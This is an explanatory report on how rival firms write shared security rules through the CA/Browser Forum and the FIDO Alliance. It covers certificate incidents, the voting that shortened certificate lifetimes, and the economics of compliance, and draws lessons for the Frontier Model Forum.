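# How rival firms set shared security rules: the CA/Browser Forum, the FIDO Alliance and their lessons for the Frontier Model Forum

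## Certificates, passkeys and the two consortia

The CA/Browser Forum and the FIDO Alliance are voluntary industry consortia in which competing companies write security rules together. The CA/Browser Forum began in 2005 and sets the minimum rules for website certificates, the signed files that let a browser tell a real site from an impostor. The FIDO Alliance began in 2012 and develops the standards behind passkeys, which let people sign in to websites and apps without a password. The two consortia have shaped how billions of people reach websites and log in to them.

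### Keys, signatures and certificates

Certificates and passkeys both rest on public-key cryptography. A computer generates two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The mathematics linking them is easy to run in one direction but, for keys of a proper size, practically impossible to reverse, so the public key does not reveal the private key. The owner signs a message by using the private key to compute a value from it. Anyone with the public key can then check that the value fits the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Anyone can also use the public key to scramble a message so that only the holder of the private key can unscramble it.

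The mathematics cannot show who owns a key. An impostor can generate a key pair as easily as a bank can, and present the public key as the bank's. A certificate guards against this by linking a website's name to a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority checks that the name and key belong together, then signs the certificate.

Suppose the operator of example.com wants a certificate so that visitors can connect securely. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes the fully automated procedure at one large authority. The site's software first asks the authority how to prove that it controls the name. The authority sets a challenge, such as placing a file at a specified address on the site, and then looks for the file from several points on the internet simultaneously. It uses several points because this first check has to run over an unprotected connection, and an attacker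 who can tamper with one route will find it much harder to tamper with several. The site's software then sends a request containing the name and the site's public key, signed with the matching private key. If the signatures are valid, the authority signs and returns a certificate and submits it to public logs that anyone can search.

When a visitor arrives, the site's server sends the certificate. The browser checks that the name matches the address, that the signature is valid and that the signer is an authority it already trusts. The server shows that it holds the private key, and the two sides agree on a temporary key, which they use to encrypt everything they exchange from then on.

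The signatures form a chain. The authority signs its own root certificate, uses the root to sign one or more intermediate certificates, and uses an intermediate to sign the certificate for example.com. No higher certificate backs the root, so the browser accepts it only because it is on a list that came with the browser or the operating system.

Most certificates show only that the applicant controlled the domain name. These *domain-validated* certificates make up 95% of those in the public logs, according to *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026), a study of what happens to certificates when domain names change hands. A swindler who registers a name one letter away from a bank's can therefore get a valid certificate for it.

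### Who decides which authorities count

The list of trusted roots is called a root store, and a browser or operating-system maker decides what goes on it through a root program. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root program, and much other software copies their lists. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026), a study of the European Union's identity scheme, describes root programs as published security standards covering encryption, transparency, audits and other practices.

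Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires an authority to apply for inclusion, file its details in a shared public database and submit to continuing review. The authority must also follow the latest version of the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements, to which Google adds some stricter rules. From September 2027, for example, Chrome will ordinarily accept no more than two roots from any one owner. If an authority doesn't meet the requirements, Google may remove its root or restrict which of its certificates Chrome accepts.

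This kind of decision is called distrust, and it can take effect gradually. Google can set a cut-off date and reject only certificates issued after it, while older ones keep working until they expire. The authority can still issue certificates, but visitors to websites that use the new ones will see a warning page, so few website owners would buy them.

Browser makers defend this discretion, but not everyone accepts it. When proposed European legislation required browsers to accept authorities approved under the EU's own scheme, the Internet Society, a non-profit group, objected that the criteria for trust should come from agreement among those concerned. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* reports that critics feared an automatic right to inclusion would displace the browser makers' security expertise.

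### Why one careless authority endangers everyone

A browser checks that a certificate was signed by an authority it trusts, but not that the website's owner chose that authority. A trusted root can therefore vouch for almost any site, as *User Profiles* (2025), a study of attacks on browsers, points out, and whoever controls one can secretly intercept traffic between a user and the site. Even a bank that picks the most careful authority is still exposed to the least careful one on the browser's list, which is why shared rules exist.

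The classic example is the 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of the security firm that investigated the breach, traces an intruder who entered the company's outer network on 17 June, reached the segment that held its certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators counted 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. One certificate covered every address under google.com, and an attacker used it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. The investigators found 298,140 IP addresses that had received this certificate, 95% of them in Iran. They considered this a very rough guide to how many people were affected, since several users can share an IP address and one user can appear under several.

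DigiNotar had noticed the breach on 19 July and by the end of the month believed it was contained. The google.com certificate stayed valid until someone posted its contents publicly on 28 August. Because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers, which also held the logs, nobody could tell which of the company's certificates were genuine. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that all certificates from the affected authorities had to be withdrawn. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of certificate issuer DigiNotar* records, but the people who bore most of the harm had never been its customers.

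Governments add to the danger because they could in principle compel certificate authorities in their jurisdiction to issue false certificates for spying. MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security*, written after the breach, cited research that found trusted authorities under the jurisdiction of around 50 countries.

One response to DigiNotar was Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs. Many browsers now refuse a certificate without proof that it was entered in at least two logs. The logs let the owner of a domain name find out about a false certificate, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one.

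A 2025 case shows both the value of the logs and their limits. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, a network company, without its permission. Fina called them internal tests. The first was issued in February 2024, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after outsiders spotted them in the logs. Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring should have caught them. Microsoft's root store included Fina, while those of Apple, Google and Mozilla did not, so Microsoft's default settings exposed its users to a risk that its rivals' users did not face. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

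In the most recent case, on 17 October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne showed the root programs that he held the private keys to eight intermediate certificates of eMudhra, an authority whose roots all four programs trusted. According to the public disclosure, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), eMudhra had generated the keys wrongly in April 2025, and for eighteen months anyone could have worked them out from the certificates without breaking in. A proper private key of this type is a number of up to 116 digits. Tsai (2026), in a blog post of the same name, quotes Ars Technica's report, which lists the keys as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. A program that tried the whole numbers in order would have found all eight in under 240 attempts.

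An attacker could have used any one of them to impersonate any website. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the same day, Apple's devices two days later and Microsoft's platforms the day after that. According to the disclosure, browsers that require public logging could not have been attacked beforehand, because the logs held no certificates issued under the eight intermediates. Much other software does not check for public logging. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes from the same report, expected a long clean-up among household devices, forgotten servers and programs that carry their own copy of the list.

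### The password problem

A certificate protects users only if they have gone to the right address. In phishing, users follow a link to a fake page at the wrong address, which collects whatever they type. Passwords are especially vulnerable to this because users prove they know the secret by handing it over. People also reuse passwords, so a thief who gets one from a badly run shop may be able to open an email account with it. Every site that accepts passwords must also store data for checking them, which an intruder can steal in bulk.

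Better methods existed before 2012, but they did not work together. The FIDO Alliance (2013) estimated that more than 100 vendors were selling proprietary sign-in systems. By its account, each needed its own integration, which could cost a website more than a million dollars for a complex system. A website that chose badly had to pay again to switch, so few took the risk. The Alliance was recruiting members at the time, so its figures are better evidence of its motives than of the market. But the difficulty is a familiar one. Websites gain little from a sign-in method until users have devices that support it, and device makers gain little until websites accept it.

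A passkey replaces the shared secret with a key pair. The user's device or password manager keeps the private key, and the relying party (the website or app that accepts the passkey) stores only the public key. At each sign-in, the user unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs a fresh challenge. A fake site gets nothing it can use because the passkey works only for the site it was created for, and a thief who breaks into the real site finds only public keys, which cannot be used to sign in.

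### The CA/Browser Forum

Certificate authorities and the major browser makers began meeting in 2005. The CA Security Council, a trade body of authorities, later described them as an informal group trying to raise the standard that every authority had to meet (*Standards and Industry Regulations Applicable to Certification Authorities*, 2013). Their first major product was the CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2007), which set out a premium certificate that required extra checks on the identity of the business behind a site. Browsers of the period marked sites that had one with a change of colour or an icon.

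These guidelines left the ordinary certificates, which most sites used, without a common rule. The Forum adopted the first Baseline Requirements in 2011, six years after it began. According to the Forum's own history (CA/Browser Forum, 2013), the requirements extended common standards to all publicly trusted website certificates and helped software makers judge which authorities to include in their root stores. The DigiNotar breach happened in the same year, though the Forum does not give it as the reason in that history. The Forum now also publishes rules for certificates that sign software and email, and for the security of the authorities' networks. It revises these rules often, and the latest change to the email rules dates from 20 November 2026.

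The CA/Browser Forum has two classes of voting member. Certificate Issuers operate certificate authorities, and Certificate Consumers make browsers and other software that relies on certificates. The Forum's *Members* list of November 2026 has thirteen Certificate Consumers, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and Brave. A ballot needs support in both classes to pass. Non-voting participants include auditors' bodies, a US government certificate authority, companies such as Cloudflare, campaign groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and private individuals.

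The CA/Browser Forum's rules govern nearly every secure website, but the Forum has little legal substance. Its *Bylaws* give it "no corporate or association status" and "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". It has no bank account. Members volunteer to pay for the website and mailing lists, and whoever hosts a meeting may ask those attending to share the cost of the room and the dinner. Elsewhere on its website, the Forum describes itself as an unincorporated association, which is hard to reconcile with the bylaws' denial of any association status. Under either description, there is no company behind the rules, and no one at the Forum can fine a certificate authority or expel it from the web.

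Root programs enforce the Baseline Requirements. Google requires certificate authorities to follow them for Chrome to keep trusting them, and under its policy no single organisation, including Google, may grant exceptions. Authorities that have never joined the Forum must also comply if they want browsers to accept their certificates.

### The FIDO Alliance

Six companies announced the FIDO (Fast IDentity Online) Alliance on 12 February 2013, having formed it the previous July. They were PayPal, the computer maker Lenovo, the chip maker Infineon, and three smaller security firms, Nok Nok Labs, Validity and Agnitio. The alliance's launch statement, *Lenovo, Nok Nok Labs, PayPal, and Validity Lead an Open Industry Alliance* (2013), blamed weak sign-in on phishing, malicious software and reused passwords, and said that repeated attempts to change users' habits had failed. The founders stood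 to gain in different ways. PayPal carried the risk of fraud on its accounts, while Validity sold fingerprint sensors and Agnitio sold voice recognition, and both stood to sell more if websites had a standard way to use these products.

The companies whose software now handles most passkeys joined the FIDO Alliance after its six founders. By November 2026 the alliance had more than forty board-level members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Samsung, Meta and OpenAI, along with banks, card networks and makers of password managers. Government bodies have their own membership class, which includes the US standards agency NIST and Germany's federal office for information security. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are members of both consortia.

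Unlike the CA/Browser Forum, the FIDO Alliance is incorporated and has a board, an office and membership fees. Its *Membership Agreement* (2015) identifies it as a non-profit mutual benefit corporation under Californian law. Its mission is to write open technical specifications that can replace passwords, run programmes that promote their adoption, and pass mature specifications on to recognised standards bodies. It also certifies products.

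Under the 2015 text of the agreement, no member has to use a FIDO specification in its own products, and any member may develop a competing one. A website that keeps using passwords faces no penalty comparable to distrust. The standards have still spread. Shamas (2026), the alliance's head of marketing, put the number of passkeys in active use at an estimated 5 billion, but acknowledged that passwords were still the most common way to sign in.

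### Free-riders, gatekeepers and a third consortium

The Frontier Model Forum is a consortium of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities specific to such models.

Free-riding, or gaining from a shared effort without doing one's share, is a useful idea for comparing the three bodies. A certificate authority that skimps on its checks saves money, yet its certificates open the same secure connection in the browser as a careful rival's, and if something goes wrong, most of the damage falls on other people. A company can also free-ride on rule-making by using a standard while leaving others to pay the engineers who draft it. This second kind does less harm, and for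 a sign-in standard such wide use is close to the goal, because every website that adopts passkeys makes them more useful to everyone else.

A gatekeeper is a firm that can shut others out of a market if they do not follow a rule. The makers of the main browsers are gatekeepers for certificate authorities, which lose their business with public websites once browsers stop accepting their certificates. Apple, Google and Microsoft have a weaker influence over passkeys. They can build passkey support into every phone and computer they supply, but they have not stopped websites that still use passwords from reaching users.

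Gatekeepers can enforce a rule, but they are also competitors with their own interests. Google makes a browser, helps write the certificate rules and decides which authorities Chrome accepts. Competition regulators have long been wary of rivals who meet to set the terms on which others may trade. The CA/Browser Forum's bylaws require face-to-face meetings to open with a warning not to discuss prices, costs, customers or business plans.

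The record of the two older consortia can therefore show whether rivals can agree on a rule strict enough to cost some of them money. It can also show what makes them keep the rule, and whether anything short of a gatekeeper is enough. Finally, it can show how far the law lets competitors write such rules together and act against a firm that breaks them.

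## What economic theory predicts about rivals setting a common standard

Competing firms that want a shared security rule first have to agree on one, and then each has to follow it even when breaking it would be cheaper. Economists model these problems separately. Certificate authorities find it harder to follow the rule than to agree on it, while the opposite is true for the companies behind passkeys.

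### Why a firm breaks a rule it supports

In an invented example, six firms can each spend 10 on security, and each firm's spending is worth 3 to every firm, itself included. If all six spend, each receives 18 and pays 10, for a net gain of 8. If one firm stops, it still receives 15 from the other five and pays nothing. Each firm is better off not spending, whatever the others do, because its own 10 brings back only 3. If all six reason this way, none of them spends and each gains nothing, although each could have gained 8.

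A firm can therefore sincerely want a rule, vote for it and then break it. It will follow the rule only if something makes up the missing 7.

If a gatekeeper catches a defector with probability *p* and imposes a loss *L*, the defector saves 7 but can expect to lose *pL*. A firm therefore does at least as well by complying when *pL* is at least 7. If the loss is 14, the gatekeeper has to catch half of all defectors. If it is 70, one in ten is enough. A distrusted certificate authority loses its whole business with public websites, so even patchy detection might keep authorities careful. Compliance should also improve when detection improves, for example after browsers began to require public logging.

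The loss deters firms only if they expect the gatekeeper to impose it. If a certificate authority thinks browser makers would act in only one case out of five, its expected loss is a fifth of the full loss. When a browser distrusts a large authority, users see warning pages on many websites and may blame the browser. So one would expect browser makers to punish small authorities more quickly than large ones, and to look for penalties that do less damage to bystanders, such as rejecting only certificates issued after a cut-off date.

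Firms that deal with each other year after year might manage without a gatekeeper. If all six stop spending on security for good as soon as anyone defects, a defector gets 15 once and nothing afterwards, while a firm that complies gets 8 every year. Complying pays for any firm that values next year's income at 47% or more of this year's, which seems a modest requirement. But the others have to notice the defection and be willing to give up on security altogether to punish one firm, which would leave the public less protected.

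### When the weakest firm sets the level

Some kinds of protection work only if every firm complies, like a flood wall of which each firm owns a stretch. For example, complying might still cost each firm 10, but each would receive 18 if all six complied and nothing if even one did not.

| Net result for each firm (invented figures) | All comply | Lone defector | The other five | None comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
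| Each firm's spending helps everyone a little | 8 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| The weakest firm sets the level | 8 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

A lone defector now saves 10 and loses 18, so each firm does best by complying as long as the others do, without any threat of punishment. But a firm that doubts even one of the others would expect to waste its 10 by complying, so an outcome where nobody complies is also stable. Each firm needs assurance that the others will comply, so they should all welcome audits and published test results.

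Website security resembles this case in that one careless authority endangers every site, but it differs because most of the loss falls on other people. Suppose an authority bears only a sixth of the 18 that a failure costs, or 3. Complying then costs it 10 and saves it 3, so it again loses 7 by complying. It would have to bear at least 10 of the 18 to recover the cost of complying. Even an authority that knows all its rivals are careful saves money by being careless, so assurance can't close the gap. Distrust can, because it moves some of the loss back to the authority that caused it.

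### Agreeing on a design

A sign-in standard needs less policing because websites that accept passkeys have their own reason to follow the specification, which is that they want passkeys to work with their visitors' devices. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, describes such standards as self-enforcing but hard to establish, since firms often wait to see whether a new technology will succeed.

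Rivals may also disagree about which technology to choose. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) model this problem with two firms. Each firm gets B if they choose different designs and a larger amount, C, if they choose the same one. The firm whose preferred design wins gets an extra D, perhaps because it owns patents on the design or has a product ready to ship. When D is close to zero, the firms can agree on a design just by meeting. As D grows, both still want a common standard, but each will push for its own design.

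Rivals can fight over a standard in a committee or in the market, where each firm commits to a design and hopes that the others follow. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared the two in a simple model. The committee was slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it did better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which the firms negotiate but any of them may go ahead without waiting for the others, did better than a committee alone.

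Consensus standard-setting is slow because firms hold out for their own proposals. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models the process as a war of attrition between two firms, each of which privately knows how good its own proposal is. Neither can pay the other to give way, and the contest ends when one concedes. A firm with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. In the model's symmetric equilibrium, the better proposal always wins, but only after a delay.

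The length of the delay depends on vested interest, *v*, which is the winner's share of the benefit minus the loser's, divided by the loser's. When a firm with a proposal of quality *q* gives up, the fraction of the standard's value that remains is (*K*/*μ*)^*v*, where *μ* is the average quality of proposals and *K* is the part of that average contributed by proposals better than *q*. Suppose *K* is half of *μ*. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, *v* is 1 and half the value is lost by the time the firm concedes. If the winner gets only a tenth more, *v* is 0.1 and the loss is about 7%. Licensing rules that narrow the gap between winner and loser therefore shorten the delay, and the better proposal still wins.

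Farrell and Simcoe also found that ending the contest early often gives a better result, even if a coin toss decides it. They suggest giving a neutral member a casting vote, or relying on a large customer or platform owner that can bypass the committee and start adoption itself. Browser makers are in a similar position to the platform owner, because they can impose a rule through their root programs even if certificate authorities block it in a CA/Browser Forum ballot. If the model is a fair guide, certificate authorities should often give way on rules they expect to face anyway. But browser makers are not neutral, so a quick decision may not be the right one.

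Simcoe tested the link between commercial stakes and delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. He followed 2,601 draft documents submitted between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was becoming commercial. He measured commercial interest by the share of addresses on each working group's mailing list that belonged to companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Busy or technically difficult groups might be slow for other reasons, so his comparison group was documents that the IETF publishes through the same process but without an endorsement. Firms have little reason to fight over these.

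Standards took 774 days on average, and the unendorsed documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to a standard relative to the unendorsed documents. Company participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, enough to add roughly eight months to a typical standard. The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for contested drafts that switch to the unendorsed track. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. He measured only time, not quality, and in his model some of the delay is useful because proposals improve while the committee argues.

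A firm that dislikes one committee may be able to take its proposal to another. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse how the sponsor of a proposal chooses a body to certify it. A body that is friendly to sponsors asks for fewer concessions, but its approval persuades fewer users, so the sponsor picks the friendliest body whose approval users will still trust. Weak proposals therefore need a stricter body than strong ones. In the model, a sponsor with few bodies to choose from has to concede more to users than it would like. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole later checked the model against the written rules of real standards bodies in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. As predicted, bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and the better standards tended to go to them.

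Certificate authorities have little choice of rules, because the root programs require them to follow the CA/Browser Forum's. In an industry where no gatekeeper has chosen the rules, the model predicts competing codes of different strictness.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The American chemical industry offers a rough test of whether firms keep shared rules without a gatekeeper. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the public turned against chemical companies in general. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes told firms to work on reducing pollution, for example, but not by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once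 a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked pollution from 1987 to 1996 using the US Environmental Protection Agency's public register of toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

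Large firms, well-known firms and firms that mainly made chemicals were more likely to be members, as one would expect, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the faster progress after 1990 came mostly from firms outside the programme.

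King and Lenox stated their finding cautiously. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during those years, so this test relied on little data. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up its members' progress, but weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

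Later studies mostly made the programme look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the objection that firms with stubborn pollution problems may have been more likely to join. One of their methods uses conditions at a firm's other plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but would not by itself change emissions at the same owner's plant in Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Members seem to have had fewer accidents than comparable firms in the same years, however. This fits the theory rather well, since an explosion damages the firm's own plant, while emissions mainly affect people nearby.

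The industry replied, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, independent auditors also had to certify every member's management system. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010. Their preliminary results showed no significant fall in emissions that they could attribute to the certification requirement. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants over the same years, found no significant effect on accidents either.

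The gatekeeper condition may explain this. Auditors can raise *p*, the chance of catching a defector, but if nothing happens to a firm that is caught, *L* is zero and so is *pL*. Here they may not even have raised *p* much, because they checked whether a firm had a management system, not how much it polluted.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. By most accounts the institute did much better. It could pass its findings to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in protecting it. Browser makers are informed, but they are only partly outsiders because they are members of the CA/Browser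 Forum.

### Membership as the incentive

Club theory suggests how rivals could keep to a common standard without an outside enforcer. A club good is something that members share and can keep from everyone else, like a private swimming pool. If a code of conduct gives its members a good reputation that outsiders can't claim, firms may accept the cost of complying in order to belong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger list the benefits that supporters of such programmes expect for firms, including fewer inspections, fewer boycotts and more trust from customers and investors.

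If membership in the six-firm example has a value *M*, a firm would rather join and comply than stay outside when *M* is at least 7. But it could also join and not comply, keeping both the benefit of membership and the money it would have spent on complying, unless the club finds out and expels it. Complying is better than cheating only if *pM* is at least 7, where *p* is now the chance of expulsion. If membership is worth 10, a firm has enough reason to join, but it will comply only if the club expels at least seven in ten cheats. A club that expels nobody will fill up with members who don't keep its rules, which is close to what King and Lenox found.

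The benefits must also be limited to the club's members. Nash, who has studied trade-association codes, points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. Clubs work better when an outsider awards a label that customers recognise. ISO 14001, for example, is an international environmental management standard with outside auditors. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies that found certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones, and another that found no link between certification and lower emissions.

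The club that matters to a certificate authority is the browser's list of trusted roots. Joining the CA/Browser Forum gives an authority a vote, but it can sell the same certificates without joining. The FIDO Alliance can offer companies a say in the specifications and a certification mark for their products, but a website gets most of the benefit of passkeys without being a member.

The numbers in these models have to come from evidence, such as the record of how often browser makers catch a careless authority and what they do to it afterwards. The models also don't distinguish good rules from bad ones. If *pL* is at least 7, a gatekeeper can enforce any rule that costs a firm 7 to follow, including one that protects nobody but suits the gatekeeper's own business.

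## How the CA/Browser Forum votes, and what its votes show

Browser makers can impose rules on certificate authorities through their root programs, but they also take proposals to a vote at the CA/Browser Forum, which publishes how every member voted. In 2019 certificate authorities defeated a proposal to limit the lifetime of website certificates to 398 days. A limit of 47 days passed in 2025, with no certificate authority voting against it.

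### From proposal to rule

Under the CA/Browser Forum's bylaws, any voting member can propose a ballot if two other members endorse it. Discussion lasts at least seven days, and each new version of the text restarts that period. If the proposer posts a version and then lets 90 days pass without opening the vote, the ballot fails. Members have exactly seven days to vote, by email to a public mailing list. Each organisation has one vote, whatever its size, and only its registered representatives can cast it.

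The chair applies these rules strictly. In the voting thread of April 2025, *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), he rejected a vote from the certificate authority SSL.com because the employee who sent it was not a registered representative. A registered colleague voted within three minutes. The chair also excluded an abstention that South Korea's interior ministry sent about four and a half hours after the deadline.

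To pass, a ballot needs two-thirds of the votes cast by Certificate Issuers and a majority of those cast by Certificate Consumers, with at least one yes in each class. For a quorum, more than half of the active members must take part. The Forum calculates the number of active members from average attendance at its last three meetings. A change to one of the Forum's guidelines takes effect only after a patent review of 30 or 60 days.

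Abstentions count towards the quorum but not towards the thresholds, so an abstention hurts a ballot much less than a no vote. If 30 issuers all vote yes or no, 11 noes block a ballot. If ten of them abstain, seven noes are enough. With a quorum of 16, a rule could in theory pass on one yes from each class and 14 abstentions.

The consumers need fewer votes to block a ballot. Only four of them (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted in April 2025, so any two could have stopped the ballot even if every certificate authority had supported it. Either class can also stop a ballot if all its members abstain, because a ballot needs at least one yes vote from each class.

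### The browsers lose a vote

According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the first Baseline Requirements let a certificate last 60 months, with a planned cut to 39 months. In 2017, Ballot 185 tried to reduce the limit to about a year, but it failed. By 2019 the limit was 825 days.

Ryan Sleevi of Google tried again in 2019 with ballot SC22, which Apple and Let's Encrypt endorsed. From April 2020, it would have limited certificates to 398 days. Sleevi's main argument was that a faulty check of who controlled a domain name could have effects for four and a half years, because an authority could rely on the check up to 825 days later and then issue a certificate valid for another 825 days. He added that some authorities had backdated certificates to get around new rules, and that website owners often forgot how to replace a certificate.

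All seven Certificate Consumers voted yes. Among the issuers, 11 voted for the ballot, 20 voted against and two abstained, according to the final tally in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2*. Thayer's (2019) early count, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC22*, listed only 19 against because it left out SwissSign. Yes votes made up 35% of the issuers' yes and no votes, about half the share the ballot needed. The same 11 votes would have been enough if 15 of the 20 opponents had abstained.

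Entrust Datacard, one of the opponents, argued on the mailing list that the ballot dealt with "hypothetical security issues" and that its supporters had provided no comprehensive analysis of the benefits (Bailey, 2019, *Ballot SC22*). Three members had polled their customers. At DigiCert, 81% of those who replied opposed the change and 70% used no automation to replace certificates. In another survey, posted in the same thread, 83% of 573 respondents were opposed. The automation figure is more informative than the opposition, because people rarely welcome a rule that gives them more work. It suggests that most of these DigiCert customers would have had to do the extra renewals by hand.

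Sleevi (2019), in the *Ballot SC22* thread, thought the survey responses showed how badly many large organisations managed their certificates. He saw their fear of renewing twice as often as an argument for modernising. Another message in the thread quoted draft guidance from the standards agency NIST, which could support either side. According to the guidance, shorter lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but lifetimes that are too short may cause outages.

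### Apple acts alone

Five months later, Apple's representative, Clint Wilson, told a Forum meeting that despite the result Apple would enforce the 398-day limit through its own root program, for certificates issued from 1 September 2020. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) record that a representative of GlobalSign, which had voted against SC22, asked whether Apple would block websites whose certificates broke the limit. Wilson said he assumed so but had to check. Google's representative supported the move at the same meeting. In May, Santoni was still asking Apple, in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020), to confirm publicly that it would treat longer-lived certificates as a breach of its root policy.

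A single browser maker was able to change the rule for everyone because a website normally presents the same certificate to all its visitors, and a new two-year certificate would no longer work on iPhones.

The Forum then updated its own text in July 2020 through ballot SC31, which Sleevi proposed and Apple and Microsoft endorsed. The ballot copied a set of browser makers' requirements, including the 398-day limit, into the Baseline Requirements. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) gives two reasons. An authority that wanted every root program to trust it already had to meet the strictest version of each rule, and it was easier to follow one document than several. Auditors also did not normally check requirements that existed only in a browser maker's policy.

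By the time of the vote on SC31, no member could have preserved the two-year certificate by voting no. The ballot passed, with 15 issuers for, four against and one abstaining. Five consumers voted for it and one abstained. HARICA, a Greek authority, voted yes but called the 398-day limit controversial. Zacharopoulos (2020) wrote on its behalf in *VOTING BEGINS* that it remained committed to making rules by industry consensus.

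The roll calls show what the 20 opponents of SC22 did afterwards.

| Issuers that voted against SC22 in 2019 | On SC31 (2020) | On SC-081v3 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voted yes | 7 | 6 |
| Voted no | 4 | 0 |
| Abstained | 1 | 3 |
| Did not vote under the same name | 8 | 11 |

Seven of them changed from no to yes in ten months. SC31 contained many other changes, so a yes vote did not necessarily mean approval of the shorter lifetime. But these authorities did not think the limit was a good enough reason to reject the rest of the ballot, now that Apple was going to enforce it anyway.

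### The schedule down to 47 days

In 2023, Google announced a plan to cut the maximum certificate lifetime again, from 398 days to 90. It planned to do this "in a future policy update or CA/Browser Forum Ballot Proposal", according to its roadmap as quoted in Sectigo's *Root Causes 284*. Dark Reading's *Google Proposes Reducing TLS Cert Lifespan to 90 Days* also mentioned both options. The ballot that eventually came to a vote was Apple's, which proposed an even shorter maximum.

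Wilson circulated a draft of SC-081 in late 2024. He opened the formal discussion on 28 January 2025 with *Discussion Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), and members voted on the third version from 4 to 11 April. Google, Mozilla and the certificate authority Sectigo endorsed it. Twenty-five issuers voted yes, none voted no and five abstained. All four consumers that voted supported it. If the five abstainers had voted no, the ballot would still have passed with 83% of the issuers' votes.

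The ballot lowers the limit in steps. It also shortens how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain name.

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

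The 200-day limit is now in force. Since 11 March 2026, SSL.com has issued certificates valid for 198 days, two days under the limit, according to its page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

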